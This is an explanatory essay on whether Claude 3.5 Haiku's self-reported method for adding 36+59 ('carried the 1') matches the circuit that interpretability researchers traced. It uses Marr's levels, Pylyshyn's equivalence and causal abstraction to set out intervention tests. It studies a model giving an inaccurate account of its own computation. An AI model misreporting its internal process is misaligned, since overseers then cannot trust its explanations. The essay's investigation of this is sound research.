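# When a language model's account of its own computation counts as wrong

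## The addition example and the question it raises

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A user can ask a chatbot built on such a model, like Claude, for an answer and then ask how it got there. The reply to the second question is the model's account of its own computation. Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside neural networks, can now compare some of these accounts with a partial picture of that computation. The two sometimes look different, and it is often unclear whether the difference makes the account wrong.

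One such case is a two-digit sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, to give 36+59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked it to say briefly how it got that, it replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1," and said it had then added the tens (3+5+1=9) to get 95. This is the method most people learn at school, and the arithmetic is correct. But the researchers had also traced part of the computation that led to the 95, and it did not look much like the school method.

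### The circuit behind the answer

Claude reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. To choose the next token, it runs the text through all of its layers once, which is called a forward pass. It then adds the new token to the text and begins another pass. Within a pass, attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, and other layers process the information at each position. To complete "36+59=", Haiku must move both numbers to the position of the equals sign and work out their sum there in a single pass, before it writes any digits.

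Studying single neurons reveals little about how this happens, because each one typically takes part in many unrelated jobs. Lindsey and colleagues instead looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to represent something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 6". They found them with a replacement model, an approximate copy of the network with some of its parts replaced by more readable ones. A circuit is a set of features that together produce a behaviour, along with the connections between them. The researchers identify circuits using attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

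For addition, they had an unusually good way to find out what a feature stands for. They took all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b between 0 and 99, and plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign, with a on one axis and b on the other. A feature tied to the size of the sum shows up as a diagonal stripe, and one tied to last digits shows up as a grid. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper that sets out the method, points out that the plot describes the feature completely within this range. The labels below are therefore based on more than a few suggestive examples.

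In rough outline, the graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" has early features that represent each number's exact value, last digit and approximate size, and this information then travels along parallel paths.

On one path, a feature for "ends in 9" feeds a feature for "add something ending in 9". That feature, together with the 6 at the end of 36, activates a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The researchers call this a lookup-table feature, because it works like one cell of a memorised addition table. The lookup-table feature then activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

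The other path works with approximate sizes. A feature for "add something near 57" feeds a lookup-table feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds "the sum is near 92". These figures can be approximate because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the approximate path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, and the last-digit path supplies the final 5, the sum must be 95.

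Ameisen and colleagues give a short argument that no feature could detect the sum directly, without the lookup step. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold, and here the total is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. A feature that detects a sum of 5 should respond to 1+4 and to 2+3. The inputs for those two problems add up to the same amount as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, because the same four contributions are involved. If 1+4 and 2+3 both pass the threshold, at least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must pass it too, so the feature also responds to a sum of 4 or of 6. The circuit therefore needs a step between copying the numbers over and reading off a property of their sum, and the lookup-table features provide this step.

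The circuit, at least as the researchers describe it, doesn't carry a 1. In the school method, the tens column gives 3+5=8, and the 1 carried from 6+9=15 makes it 9. In the circuit, the 9 comes from the estimate of the sum's size, which uses 36 and 59 as wholes and comes out near 92 without any input from the ones column.

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. Researchers test it with interventions, in which they change some of the original model's internal activity and observe the effect on the output. Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph included a group of "Texas" features between the prompt and the answer. When the researchers suppressed that group and activated "California" features in its place, the model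 answered "Sacramento". Ameisen and colleagues also ran interventions on the addition circuit, and the results largely matched the graph. For example, suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98.

### Where the account comes from

Haiku seems to add the same way in the conversation where it gave its account as it does when completing the bare formula "calc: 36+59=". Lindsey and colleagues traced back from 95 in the longer conversation too, and they found the same set of input, addition, lookup-table and sum features. The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in places with no visible sum. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959+36 gives 1995. The model therefore seems to use this feature for addition in general, not just on one prompt.

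The researchers had wondered whether Claude could describe the heuristics it was using, and they concluded, "Apparently not!" They took the exchange as a simple example of a capability into which the model has no "metacognitive" insight. They suggested that this happens because a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote in its training text, but learns to do sums through a training process that adjusts the network directly and shows it no method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says more softly that Claude "seems to be unaware" of the strategies it learned.

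The order of events makes this explanation plausible. The model produced the 95 in one forward pass. It then wrote the account in later passes, one per token, with the question and the answer already in its context. The account therefore cannot have helped to produce the answer. A system that had never added anything could also write the same account by reading "36+59" and "95" and giving the steps a schoolbook would put between them.

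A later account may still draw on the earlier computation. Attention layers let a later pass read activity at earlier positions in the text, and there is some evidence that models use this to answer questions about themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply. In its next turn, the model disowned the word as an accident. When he also injected a pattern of activity for "bread" at a point before the word, the model accepted the word as intended, so its later statement depended on its earlier activity as well as on the text. Lindsey stresses that failures are still the norm in such tests. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines related experiments and concludes that the evidence so far does not establish that models monitor their own internal states. Nobody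 has shown whether the model's account draws on the earlier computation in the addition case. Lindsey and colleagues describe a trace back from the 95, but not from the words "carried the 1".

Lindsey's criteria for introspection separate whether an account is correct from where it comes from. Accuracy requires that the description be true of the internal state, while grounding requires that the description would have changed if the state had been different. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, though it may only be repeating what it was trained to say. Likewise, Haiku could have copied its account of the sum from schoolbooks and still have correctly described what it did. So even if Haiku lacked insight into its computation, that doesn't show its account is false.

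### Two readings of the same sentence

On one reading, Haiku's account is false. It describes carrying a 1 and adding it to the tens, but the traced circuit has no such step. It describes steps in sequence, although the circuit's paths run in parallel. It also leaves out the estimate of size, which the circuit needs to reach 95. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that, as far as their tools show, the model uses "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program", whereas the account describes a coherent procedure. Someone who believed the account would also expect the wrong mistakes, such as 85, which a person gets by forgetting to carry. There is no particular reason for a rough estimate combined with a last digit to produce that error.

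On the other reading, the account describes the same process more coarsely. Part of the network does combine the 6 with the 9, and the final 5 does come from there. The tens digit is 9 and not 8 because the ones are large enough to push the total past 90, and "carried the 1" might be a short way of saying so. Every usable description leaves things out, including the researchers' own. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three paths (low precision, moderate precision and last digit), and Anthropic's public summary reduces them to two, but that omission doesn't make the summary false.

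Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, lean towards this second reading, though they oppose taking models at their word. They place the 36+59 case among "latent shortcuts", where a model reaches its answer partly by a route it does not mention, and they call the reasoning text in such cases "lossy, not false". In their view, an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate, even if it does not list every internal operation.

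By that standard, however, "lossy" seems too weak a label for Haiku's account, at least on the evidence of the graph. The account leaves out the lookup tables, which is a loss, but it also adds a carried 1. Consider a program that sorts a list of names by splitting it in half, sorting the halves and merging them. A description that says only that the program puts the names in alphabetical order is true, though it leaves out nearly everything. A description that says the program repeatedly swaps neighbours is false at any level of detail, even though both methods return the same list. Whether Haiku's account is wrong therefore depends largely on whether anything in Haiku plays the part of the carried 1, perhaps spread over many features or in a form that the graph does not show.

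### What a judge has to settle

Whether Haiku's account is wrong depends on what it claims. "How did you get that?" can be a request for a justification of the answer or for a report of the process that produced it. A teacher who is asked this may well show why 95 is right without trying to report what they had just been thinking. If Haiku's reply was a justification of this kind, no fact about its circuits could contradict it. At most, one could object that it answered a different question.

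If the reply is instead a claim about steps inside the model, it must be definite enough to test. If some part of the network's activity represents a carried 1, then changing only that part should change the tens digit in a predictable way, and a judge has to say in advance what the change would be.

Such a test can still mislead. Researchers with enough freedom in where and how they search a network may find something that behaves like a carry by accident. If they find nothing, they may just have looked in the wrong place. Before drawing a conclusion from either result, they need some idea of how easily they could have gotten the same result if that conclusion were wrong.

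The remaining possibility is that the error lies in the researchers' tools. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that some of the mechanisms they see may be artefacts of the tools. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an explanation derived from a replacement model explains the replacement, and applies to the original only if the replacement is faithful. Interventions reduce this problem because the original model produces the answer "Sacramento", but they do not remove it, because the features that researchers manipulate still come from the replacement model. If the replacement model has missed a carry that Haiku performs, the diagram is wrong and Haiku's account may be right.

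## What the account claims: a result, a justification or a procedure

The easiest defence of Haiku's account is that it describes the sum at a higher level than the circuit does. This defence depends on the meaning of "level", a word researchers use in at least three ways. In the best-known sense, from the study of vision, the account and the circuit are on the same level, so they can contradict each other.

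### Marr's cash register

The neuroscientist David Marr set out three levels of analysis in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), using a supermarket cash register as his example.

The computational level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds because of what shoppers expect from a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr says that these conditions define addition, although they also fit some other operations, such as arithmetic on a clock with ten hours, where 6+9=5. Either way, someone can say what the register computes, and why that is the right thing to compute, without saying how it does so, which is Marr's main point.

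The algorithmic level describes how the numbers are represented and what steps turn the inputs into the output. Arabic numerals split thirty-seven into 3 tens and 7 ones, while binary splits it into powers of two (100101). Each representation makes some facts easy to read off and others hard. Marr's example of an algorithm for a cash register is "adding the least significant digits first and 'carrying' if the sum exceeds 9".

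The implementational level covers the physical parts. A child who adds two numbers from right to left on paper may be following the same algorithm as the register, though the child uses a pencil and the register transistors. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays noughts and crosses by the standard unbeatable method.

Haiku's account matches Marr's example of an algorithm almost exactly. A computational-level description would include only that the model added 36 and 59 because the user wanted the sum, and would leave out the ones, the tens and the carrying. Marr did not always use three levels. He used two in an earlier report, *Representing Visual Information*, and four in *Visual Information Processing*, but both texts separate what a system computes from the algorithm it uses. *Representing Visual Information* gives the example of the Fourier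 transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, and the fast Fourier transform, one method of calculating it. Carrying is likewise one method of calculating a sum.

The researchers' description of the circuit is algorithmic too. Last digits and approximate sizes are representations, and looking up, estimating and combining are steps. Marr says that algorithms for the same task can differ in whether they work serially or in parallel, so the account's sequence and the circuit's parallel paths are two different algorithms. He also rejected an algorithm of his own while keeping the computational theory above it, which describes what the brain computes. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes to judge depth, but evidence from human perception later convinced them that the brain uses a different one.

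A more careful defence would treat the account as a computational-level description despite its wording. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that symbols and rules can be the right computational-level description of something whose mechanism is not symbolic, and that using a particular formalism doesn't commit anyone to a particular level. For addition, the column method could define the sum of two written numbers, and Haiku's network could come very close to computing that function by other means.

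Haiku may well compute the same function that carrying computes, but that isn't enough to make "I carried the 1" a true account of how it added 36 and 59. Counting up from 36 one at a time, 59 times, computes the same function. If that were enough, "I counted up from 36" would also be true, as would a description of any other method that works, and someone who asked how the model got 95 would learn nothing from the answer. The defence that the account is "only higher-level" works only if carrying is a coarser description of the steps the network actually takes.

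### Coarser descriptions and smaller parts

A description's grain is how detailed it is, and grain can vary within a single one of Marr's levels. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give an example from machine learning in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Stochastic gradient descent is a method of training a network by making many small adjustments that reduce its error. The Adam algorithm is a version of it that specifies how to make the adjustments, and an implementation of Adam must also set a number called the learning rate. Each description is more detailed than the last, but all three are about how to train the network.

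The school method can also be described in more or less detail. In detail, a person recalls that 6+9 is 15, writes the 5, holds the 1 in mind, recalls that 3+5 is 8 and adds the 1. "Add the ones, carry, add the tens" leaves out the recalling and the writing, but it is still true of anyone who followed those steps.

The circuit can also be described more coarsely. One such description is that the model got the last digit of the sum from the last digits of the two numbers, and the rest from the sum's approximate size. An even coarser one is that the last digits determined the 5 and something else helped to determine the 9, which is also true of the school method. Haiku's account is more specific than this shared description, because it identifies the something else as a carried 1. The account can be a coarse version of what the circuit does only if something in the network plays the role of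 that carried 1, and the theory of causal abstraction provides a formal test for this.

"Level" can also refer to parts and wholes. The philosopher Carl Craver places a mechanism at one level, its working parts at the level below, and their parts below that. Haiku would then be above its layers, and the layers above their neurons. Marr's three levels, by contrast, all apply to the same thing, whatever its size, even the single lookup-table feature for 6 and 9. Someone can ask what that feature detects, what rule it uses to combine its inputs, and which neurons carry it. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who propose using Marr's framework to study neural networks, cite the philosophers William Bechtel and Oron Shagrir (2015) for the view that each of Marr's levels adds something to the understanding of a system that the others do not.

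A model's account of its computation isn't on a higher Marr level just because it never mentions features or neurons. A description of small parts can still describe steps, as when a mechanic explains how each gear in a clock turns the next.

### Same answers, same information, same steps

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a model of a mind can match the mind. The two are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also produce those outputs by the same steps. Any two systems that add correctly are weakly equivalent, whatever steps they use, so checking Haiku's sums cannot show that it carries digits from one column to the next.

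Weak equivalence also depends on the range of inputs. A list of 10,000 stored answers matches the school method on all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, but it has no answer for 136+259. The school method still works there because its carry rule, stored once, applies at every digit position. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) treats this as the difference between memorising and knowing.

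The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, partly with grammar in mind, described an intermediate case that he called level 1.5 because it falls between Marr's first and second levels. A description at this level gives the information a system uses but doesn't specify the procedure. For example, a linguist may claim that speakers draw on a certain rule without claiming to know when or how they apply it. This claim is stronger than the claim that speakers produce the right sentences, but weaker than a list of the steps they follow.

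The table applies these distinctions to four ways of getting 95. All four are weakly equivalent for numbers up to 99, as long as each works without mistakes.

| Method | Information it draws on | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| School method | Sums of single digits; ten ones make one ten | Add the ones, carry, add the tens |
| Haiku's circuit, as traced | Last digits of single-digit sums; approximate sums of whole numbers | Find the last digit and the approximate size in parallel, then combine them |
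| Stored answers | 10,000 separate sums | Find the entry for 36 and 59 |
| Counting up | The order of the numbers | Start at 36 and go up by one, 59 times |

None of the other three methods is strongly equivalent to the school method. At level 1.5 the account and the circuit are closer. In both, the model uses the fact that 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. The account also implies that the model used the fact that 6+9 is more than 9, but the graph shows no separate use of that fact. However, the size estimate uses the full numbers, including their ones digits, so the weaker claim that the size of the ones digits affected the tens digit could be true even if the model never carried anything.

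Strong equivalence also depends on what counts as a step. Pylyshyn said this depends on the system's basic operations, or its architecture. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, note that the cognitive theorists Allen Newell and John Anderson also wanted to separate algorithms from the architecture that runs them. If a language model's basic operation is a whole forward pass, Haiku produced 95 in one step, and there is nothing inside that step for an account to describe. If the basic operations are the effects of features on one another, Haiku took many steps, and the account could be right or wrong about them.

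### What counts as the algorithm in a network

An engineer who designs a cash register chooses an algorithm and then builds something to carry it out, but nobody chose an algorithm for Haiku's addition. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that without some interpretation of a trained network, Marr's levels apply to it only trivially, with lists of numbers as the representations and the forward pass as the algorithm. They contrast this with earlier work by Hamrick and Mohamed, who applied the levels to how a network learns, treating the learning rule as the algorithm and the network's architecture as part of the implementation. That scheme is useful for people who design networks, but it doesn't describe what a trained network does when it adds.

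Researchers who apply the levels to trained networks disagree about which tools study which level. Ku and colleagues place circuits at the implementational level, along with sparse autoencoders, which are tools that split a network's activity into readable features. For the algorithmic level, they rely on behaviour, such as patterns of errors or judgements of how similar two things are. He and colleagues also treat circuit studies as work on implementation, but they list sparse autoencoders among the advances at the algorithmic level. According to *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025), research on networks' internal mechanisms "shines at the implementation level" and meets research on prompting at the algorithmic level. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) instead defines the whole field of mechanistic interpretability as translating networks' inner computations into algorithms that people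 can understand.

Defending Haiku's account with the first of these schemes would confuse a research method with what researchers find by using it. The defence would be that circuits are implementation and carrying is an algorithm, so the two descriptions have different subjects and could both be true. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides interpretability work into finding the part of a network responsible for a behaviour and then interpreting what that part does as an algorithm. The list of Haiku's active features comes from the first kind of work. The statement that seems to conflict with Haiku's account, "It finds the last digit and the approximate size separately", comes from the second. Ku and colleagues also say that neural networks blur the line between implementation and algorithm, and they credit circuit research with finding "distributed,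 multi-part algorithms".

The circuit is also only one possible description of the steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the circuit framework a high-level abstraction and one way among others to model a mechanism. In the 1990s, for example, researchers described recurrent networks, which read input one item at a time, as machines that switch between a small number of states. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which is about consciousness in AI, splits Marr's lowest level, implementation, into three because the term can mean several things. The circuit is therefore evidence about Haiku's algorithm, but it doesn't rule out a second true description that includes a carry.

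Whether two models use the same algorithm can depend on the grain at which their steps are described. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) compares 29 accurate transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and concludes that "the algorithm is invariant, the implementation is not". It counts the decision whether to carry at each digit as part of the algorithm, and the delay before a model works out a carry that runs through several digits as implementation. This delay was two tokens for numbers of five or six digits and three tokens for eight. The division seems sensible, but someone who cared about timing could call the delay a difference in steps and conclude that the models use different algorithms. He and colleagues ask researchers to state which level each claim belongs to, and a judge of Haiku's account should also state the grain.

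### What "how did you get that?" asks for

A reply to this question can state a result, justify an answer or report a procedure. Haiku's reply could be doing any of these, and different facts would make it false in each case.

Read only as a statement of the result, the account means that the model added 36 and 59 and got 95. It would be false if the total were wrong, or if the model were computing something other than a sum that happened to give 95 here. Ku and colleagues describe a case where a correct answer can hide a different computation. When researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29, probably because 30 is more common in text. A system with that pattern isn't simply counting, even when its answer is correct. Nothing in the 36+59 exchange suggests a similar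 problem, so the account is true on this reading, though it would be just as true of a model that had memorised the answer.

As a justification, the account is an argument that 95 is correct. It fails if one of its lines is false, such as 6+9=14, or if the lines don't lead to the conclusion. Haiku's lines are all true and lead to 95, so the justification is good, and it would still be good if the model had guessed the answer.

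Choi argues that a model's explanation should usually be read as a justification. He thinks the complaint that language models cannot explain themselves confuses an explanation with a trace of internal activity. Someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer, and people who answer don't report their neural activity either. A model can give such reasons, and they are correct when they fit the subject matter.

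Choi is right that nobody who asks this question wants a list of activations. But he considers only two kinds of explanation, reasons and traces of mechanism, and Marr's algorithmic level falls between them. "I carried the 1" doesn't mention activations, but it is about what the speaker did. Choi's example is also a "why" question, whereas the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer. Haiku replied in the first person and the past tense, with the steps in order, though it could have justified the answer without mentioning itself by writing that 6+9=15 and 30+50+15=95.

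This wording is not conclusive, because mathematicians write "we then divided both sides by two" without meaning to report what they actually did. It might help to ask the model whether it went through these steps when it produced 95 or is showing why 95 is right. Without that follow-up, the natural reading is that the account reports a procedure, since that is the literal meaning of the words. If the account is instead read as a justification, it gives no information about how Haiku adds.

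The judgement would be different if Haiku had written out the column sum before giving its answer. "I carried the 1" could then be true of the written working, whatever happened inside each forward pass. But the researchers had asked for a one-word answer, so there was no written working to describe.

As a report of a procedure, the account makes several claims, each of which can be wrong separately. The first is that the model added 6 and 9 to get 15. The graph partly supports this, since the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5", which would also be true of a sum of 5 or 25. The second claim is that the model carried the 1 to the tens, and the third is that it got the 9 by adding 3, 5 and that 1. The graph shows neither. The account also puts the steps in order, but within a single forward pass this can reasonably be taken to mean only that the tens digit depended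 on the carry, which is already part of the third claim.

The report is false if nothing in the network represents the carried 1. It is also false if something represents a carry but the tens digit doesn't depend on it. For example, a network could represent that 6+9 is more than 9 without using that fact, and Haiku would still be wrong to say that it got 95 by carrying the 1.

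## Writing the account as a causal model and testing it

If Haiku carried a 1, removing that carry and changing nothing else should lower the answer by ten. A causal model specifies all such consequences. It is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a rule that determines its value from the values of others. Intervening on the model means replacing one or more of these rules with a fixed value and letting the remaining rules determine what follows. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) builds on these definitions to state when a simple algorithm is a faithful description of a neural network.

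### The rival models as equations

Call the tens and ones digits of the first number A and a, and those of the second number B and b. For 36+59, A is 3, a is 6, B is 5 and b is 9. The carry model, which is Haiku's account in causal form, has four variables between these digits and the answer:

- Ones sum: S = a + b
- Last digit: D = S, minus 10 if S is 10 or more
- Carry: C = 1 if S is 10 or more, otherwise 0
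- Tens: T = A + B + C
- Answer = 10 × T + D

For 36+59 this gives S=15, D=5, C=1 and T=9, so the answer is 95. Each part of Haiku's account has its own variable. "6+9=15" is a claim about S, "carried the 1" is about C, and "3+5+1=9" is about T. If we intervene to set C to 0, T becomes 8 and the answer becomes 85.

The two-path model is a simplified version of the circuit that Anthropic's researchers traced:

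- Last digit: D = a + b, minus 10 if that is 10 or more
- Size estimate: E = roughly the first number plus the second
- Answer = the number ending in D that is nearest to E

For 36+59, D is 5 and E is near 92, so the answer is 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Choosing the closest number is a simple assumption that gives definite predictions. The researchers found that the two paths reinforce answers that fit both, but this isn't an exact formula for combining D and E. In another version, the size path supplies the tens digit, 9, and the model puts D after it.

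Both models add correctly if the size estimate is never off by 5 or more, so Haiku's perfect score on the researchers' addition prompts is consistent with both.

### When a simple model is true of a network

No component of Haiku is labelled C, so a researcher first needs an alignment map to compare the carry model with the network. The map has two parts. One assigns a separate set of network components to each variable of the carry model and puts the remaining components into a leftover set. The other translates the activity in each variable's set into a value of that variable. A candidate alignment for C might pick out a group of features and read their activity as 1 above some level and 0 below it.

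Suppose N is the network and H is the simple model. H is an exact abstraction of N, under a given alignment, if

τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i that the alignment covers. Run(N, i) is the complete state of the network after the intervention, τ translates that state into values of H's variables, and ω translates the intervention itself into one on H. A researcher can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the simple model, and must end up in the same place either way. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues point out that two models related like this agree about what would happen under the interventions, as well as about what does happen.

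This standard is demanding because the intermediate variables have to match too. If the activity aligned with C changes from 1 to 0 while the network computes 36+59, the activity aligned with T must change from 9 to 8, and the network must answer 85.

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activity in some part of it. They then run the network on another input, the base, replacing that part's activity with the recorded activity. In the simple model, they give the matching variable the value it has for the source. They use recorded activity because most arbitrary numbers would never occur in normal use, and nothing would determine what those numbers mean. If two sources produce identical activity in that part of the network but the simple model gives the matching variable different values for them, the alignment has already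 failed.

Geiger and Icard's groups have used a task with shapes to show how this works. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. If the base is two squares followed by a triangle and a pentagon, only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. Replacing the result for the second pair with the result from a source whose second pair matches changes the algorithm's answer to True, even though the correct answer for the base is still False. If a network runs this algorithm, making the same replacement inside it should also change its answer to True.

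Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it would follow the algorithm. With three shapes and four positions there are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two. The equation held for every swap that the alignment covers. Trained networks were harder to match to the algorithm. The researchers couldn't find groups of neurons that lined up with the two checks, and they found the algorithm only when they rotated the activity, describing it along new axes that each combine many neurons. Trained networks spread information across neurons, so some freedom in choosing the axes is necessary, but with enough freedom a match is little evidence that the network follows the algorithm.

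### How much a description can leave out

In this theory, a coarse description doesn't have to match everything in the network. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. When a variable is dropped, its causes act directly on its effects in the simpler model.

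Geiger and colleagues illustrate all three with a tiny network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x and y. One unit holds x−y, or 0 if that is negative. Another holds y−x, or 0 if that is negative, and a third holds x+y. The output is half the sum of the three. For 7 and 4, the units hold 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. They drop the unit for x+y, merge the other two into a single variable, and reduce that variable to two values, 1 if x is at least as large as y and 0 otherwise. The result is the familiar procedure of checking which number is larger and outputting it.

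This description gives the right output for every pair of numbers, but the last simplification appears to fail the paper's own equation. With 7 and 4 as the base and 9 and 1 as the source, the first number is larger in both pairs, so the simplified variable is 1 either way. Replacing its base value with its source value should therefore leave the answer at 7. In the network, however, the same swap changes the two merged units from 3 and 0 to 8 and 0. Since x+y is still 11, the output is 9.5, which isn't one of the numbers. The network uses the size of the difference, but the simplified variable records only which number is larger. "It checks which is larger" sounds like a fair summary of those units, and checking the network's ordinary answers would not reveal the problem.

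Coarsening can also make a description true but uninformative. Geiger and colleagues write out bubble sort, which sorts a list by swapping neighbouring items, as a causal model with a variable for every comparison. They drop the comparisons, leaving only the successive versions of the list, and then merge those versions and keep just the final one. The resulting model contains only the unsorted list and the sorted list, so it is equally true of any other sorting method.

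The same thing happens to the carry model. If we remove S, the last digit and the carry depend directly on a and b. If we also remove C, T is A+B, plus 1 if a+b is 10 or more. Removing D and T leaves only the rule that the answer equals the first number plus the second. This model has no intermediate variable to intervene on, and it is true of any correct adder. Removing whatever the network fails to match therefore eventually reduces Haiku's account to the claim that Haiku outputs the sum.

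The carry model is more useful when it is simplified only partway, leaving D as its only intermediate variable. Changing D from 5 to 3 during 36+59 then gives 93, because the tens digit no longer depends on anything the intervention changed. The two-path model also gives 93. The two models now amount to nearly the same claim, that the network computes the last digit in a separate part and uses it in the answer. They differ over S and C, so a test of whether Haiku carried has to target one of those variables.

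### A swap that separates the rivals

If the base is 36+59 and the source is 31+52, the intervention replaces the ones pair 6+9 with 1+2. In the carry model, S becomes 3, so D is 3, C is 0, T is 8 and the answer is 83. In the two-path model, D also becomes 3, but the size estimate stays near 92, so the answer is 93. These predictions, like the others in the table below, are calculated from the two sets of equations and are not published results.

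| Change made during 36+59 | Carry model | Two-path model, nearest number to 92 | Two-path model, tens digit from size path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones pair becomes 1+2 | 83 | 93 | 93 |
| Ones pair becomes 9+9 | 98 | 88 | 98 |
| Ones pair becomes 6+6 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Carry alone becomes 0 | 85 | No such variable | No such variable |
| The prompt becomes 31+52 | 83 | 83 | 83 |

The last row shows why the researcher has to make the swap inside the network. If the researcher changes the digits in the prompt, the size path also receives the new numbers, and every correct adder answers 83. The researcher must leave the size path with 36 and 59 while giving the ones path 1 and 2. The prediction of 93 then tolerates some error in the estimate, because 83 becomes the nearest number ending in 3 only if the estimate falls below 88.

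Results other than 83 and 93 would also be informative. An answer of 95 would suggest that the replaced activity didn't matter for this sum, or that the network had another copy of the same information. An answer of 85 would suggest that the researcher had changed something that works like the carry without changing the last digit.

An answer of 83 would be strong evidence for the carry model, since in the two-path model changing the ones pair can't lower the tens digit here. An answer of 93 would be weaker evidence against the carry model. The obvious place to make the swap is the lookup-table features for 6 and 9, which identify the pair and so contain enough information to work out the carry. But the rest of the network might use these features only for the last digit and get the carry from somewhere else. The researcher would then have aligned S with activity that functions only as D,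 and a defender of the carry model could propose a different alignment.

The row for the carry alone tests Haiku's claim more directly. The test is whether replacing some part of the network's activity, and nothing else, with activity from a sum that doesn't carry changes the answer from 95 to 85. If one such replacement worked across many sums, it would largely vindicate the account. Failing to find one would count against the account only to the extent that the search was thorough.

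### What the published interventions separate

None of the interventions that Anthropic's researchers describe for this circuit replaces a pair of ones digits that carries with a pair that doesn't. For 36+59, they mainly suppressed groups of features by setting each feature's activity to the negative of its original value. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features gave 98, which they noticed keeps the original tens digit and has the last digit of 9+9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, with the last digit of 6+6, but the model answered 91. They cautioned readers against putting much weight on this kind of numerology.

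Even if both answers had matched the carry model's predictions, they would be little evidence about carrying. Both 9+9 and 6+6 are more than 9, so the carry model keeps C at 1 and the tens digit at 9, which gives 98 and 92. A two-path model that takes its tens digit from the size path gives the same two answers. The leading 9 in the observed answers, 98 and 91, therefore fits both models.

The answer 98 is a problem for the version of the two-path model that picks the number nearest to 92, because that version should give 88, which is 4 away, rather than 98, which is 6 away. A reasonable repair is to include the more precise size path that the traced circuit has alongside the rough one, since any combined estimate above 93 would make 98 nearer than 88. But this adjustment is made after seeing the result, and the carry model gives 98 without any adjustment.

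Suppression also isn't an interchange intervention. No prompt gives the "ends in 6" features negative activity, so an alignment built from the network's normal activity assigns no value to a suppressed 6. The carry model therefore makes no prediction for a sum in which one digit's features have negative activity, although it makes a definite one for 9+9.

An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues comes closer to a proper swap. It uses the *Polymer* citation, where Haiku in effect adds 36 to 1959. The researchers replaced the lookup-table features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the features control the last digit, but not evidence for or against a carry, because 9+9 carries just as 6+9 does. Both the carry model and the two-path model, which attaches the 8 to an unchanged "199", predict 1998. Replacing the same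 features with those for 1 and 2 would have distinguished the two models, since the carry model predicts 1983 and the two-path model predicts 1993.

The effects on other features are stronger evidence than these answers. When the researchers suppressed the ones-digit features of either number in 36+59, activity fell all along the ones path, in the lookup-table features for 6 and 9, the "ends in 5" features and the features for 95. Activity on the size path, including the "the sum is near 92" features, mostly stayed the same. In the carry model, the tens digits alone give 80, and the total reaches the nineties only because the ones sum adds another ten. If the "near 92" features had received that ten from the ones path, suppressing the path should have weakened them or shifted activity towards features for "near 82".

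In the reverse test, the researchers suppressed the approximate-size features of either number, which weakened the size path but did not affect the ones path. This result fits both models, because the tens digits don't affect the ones digit in the school method either.

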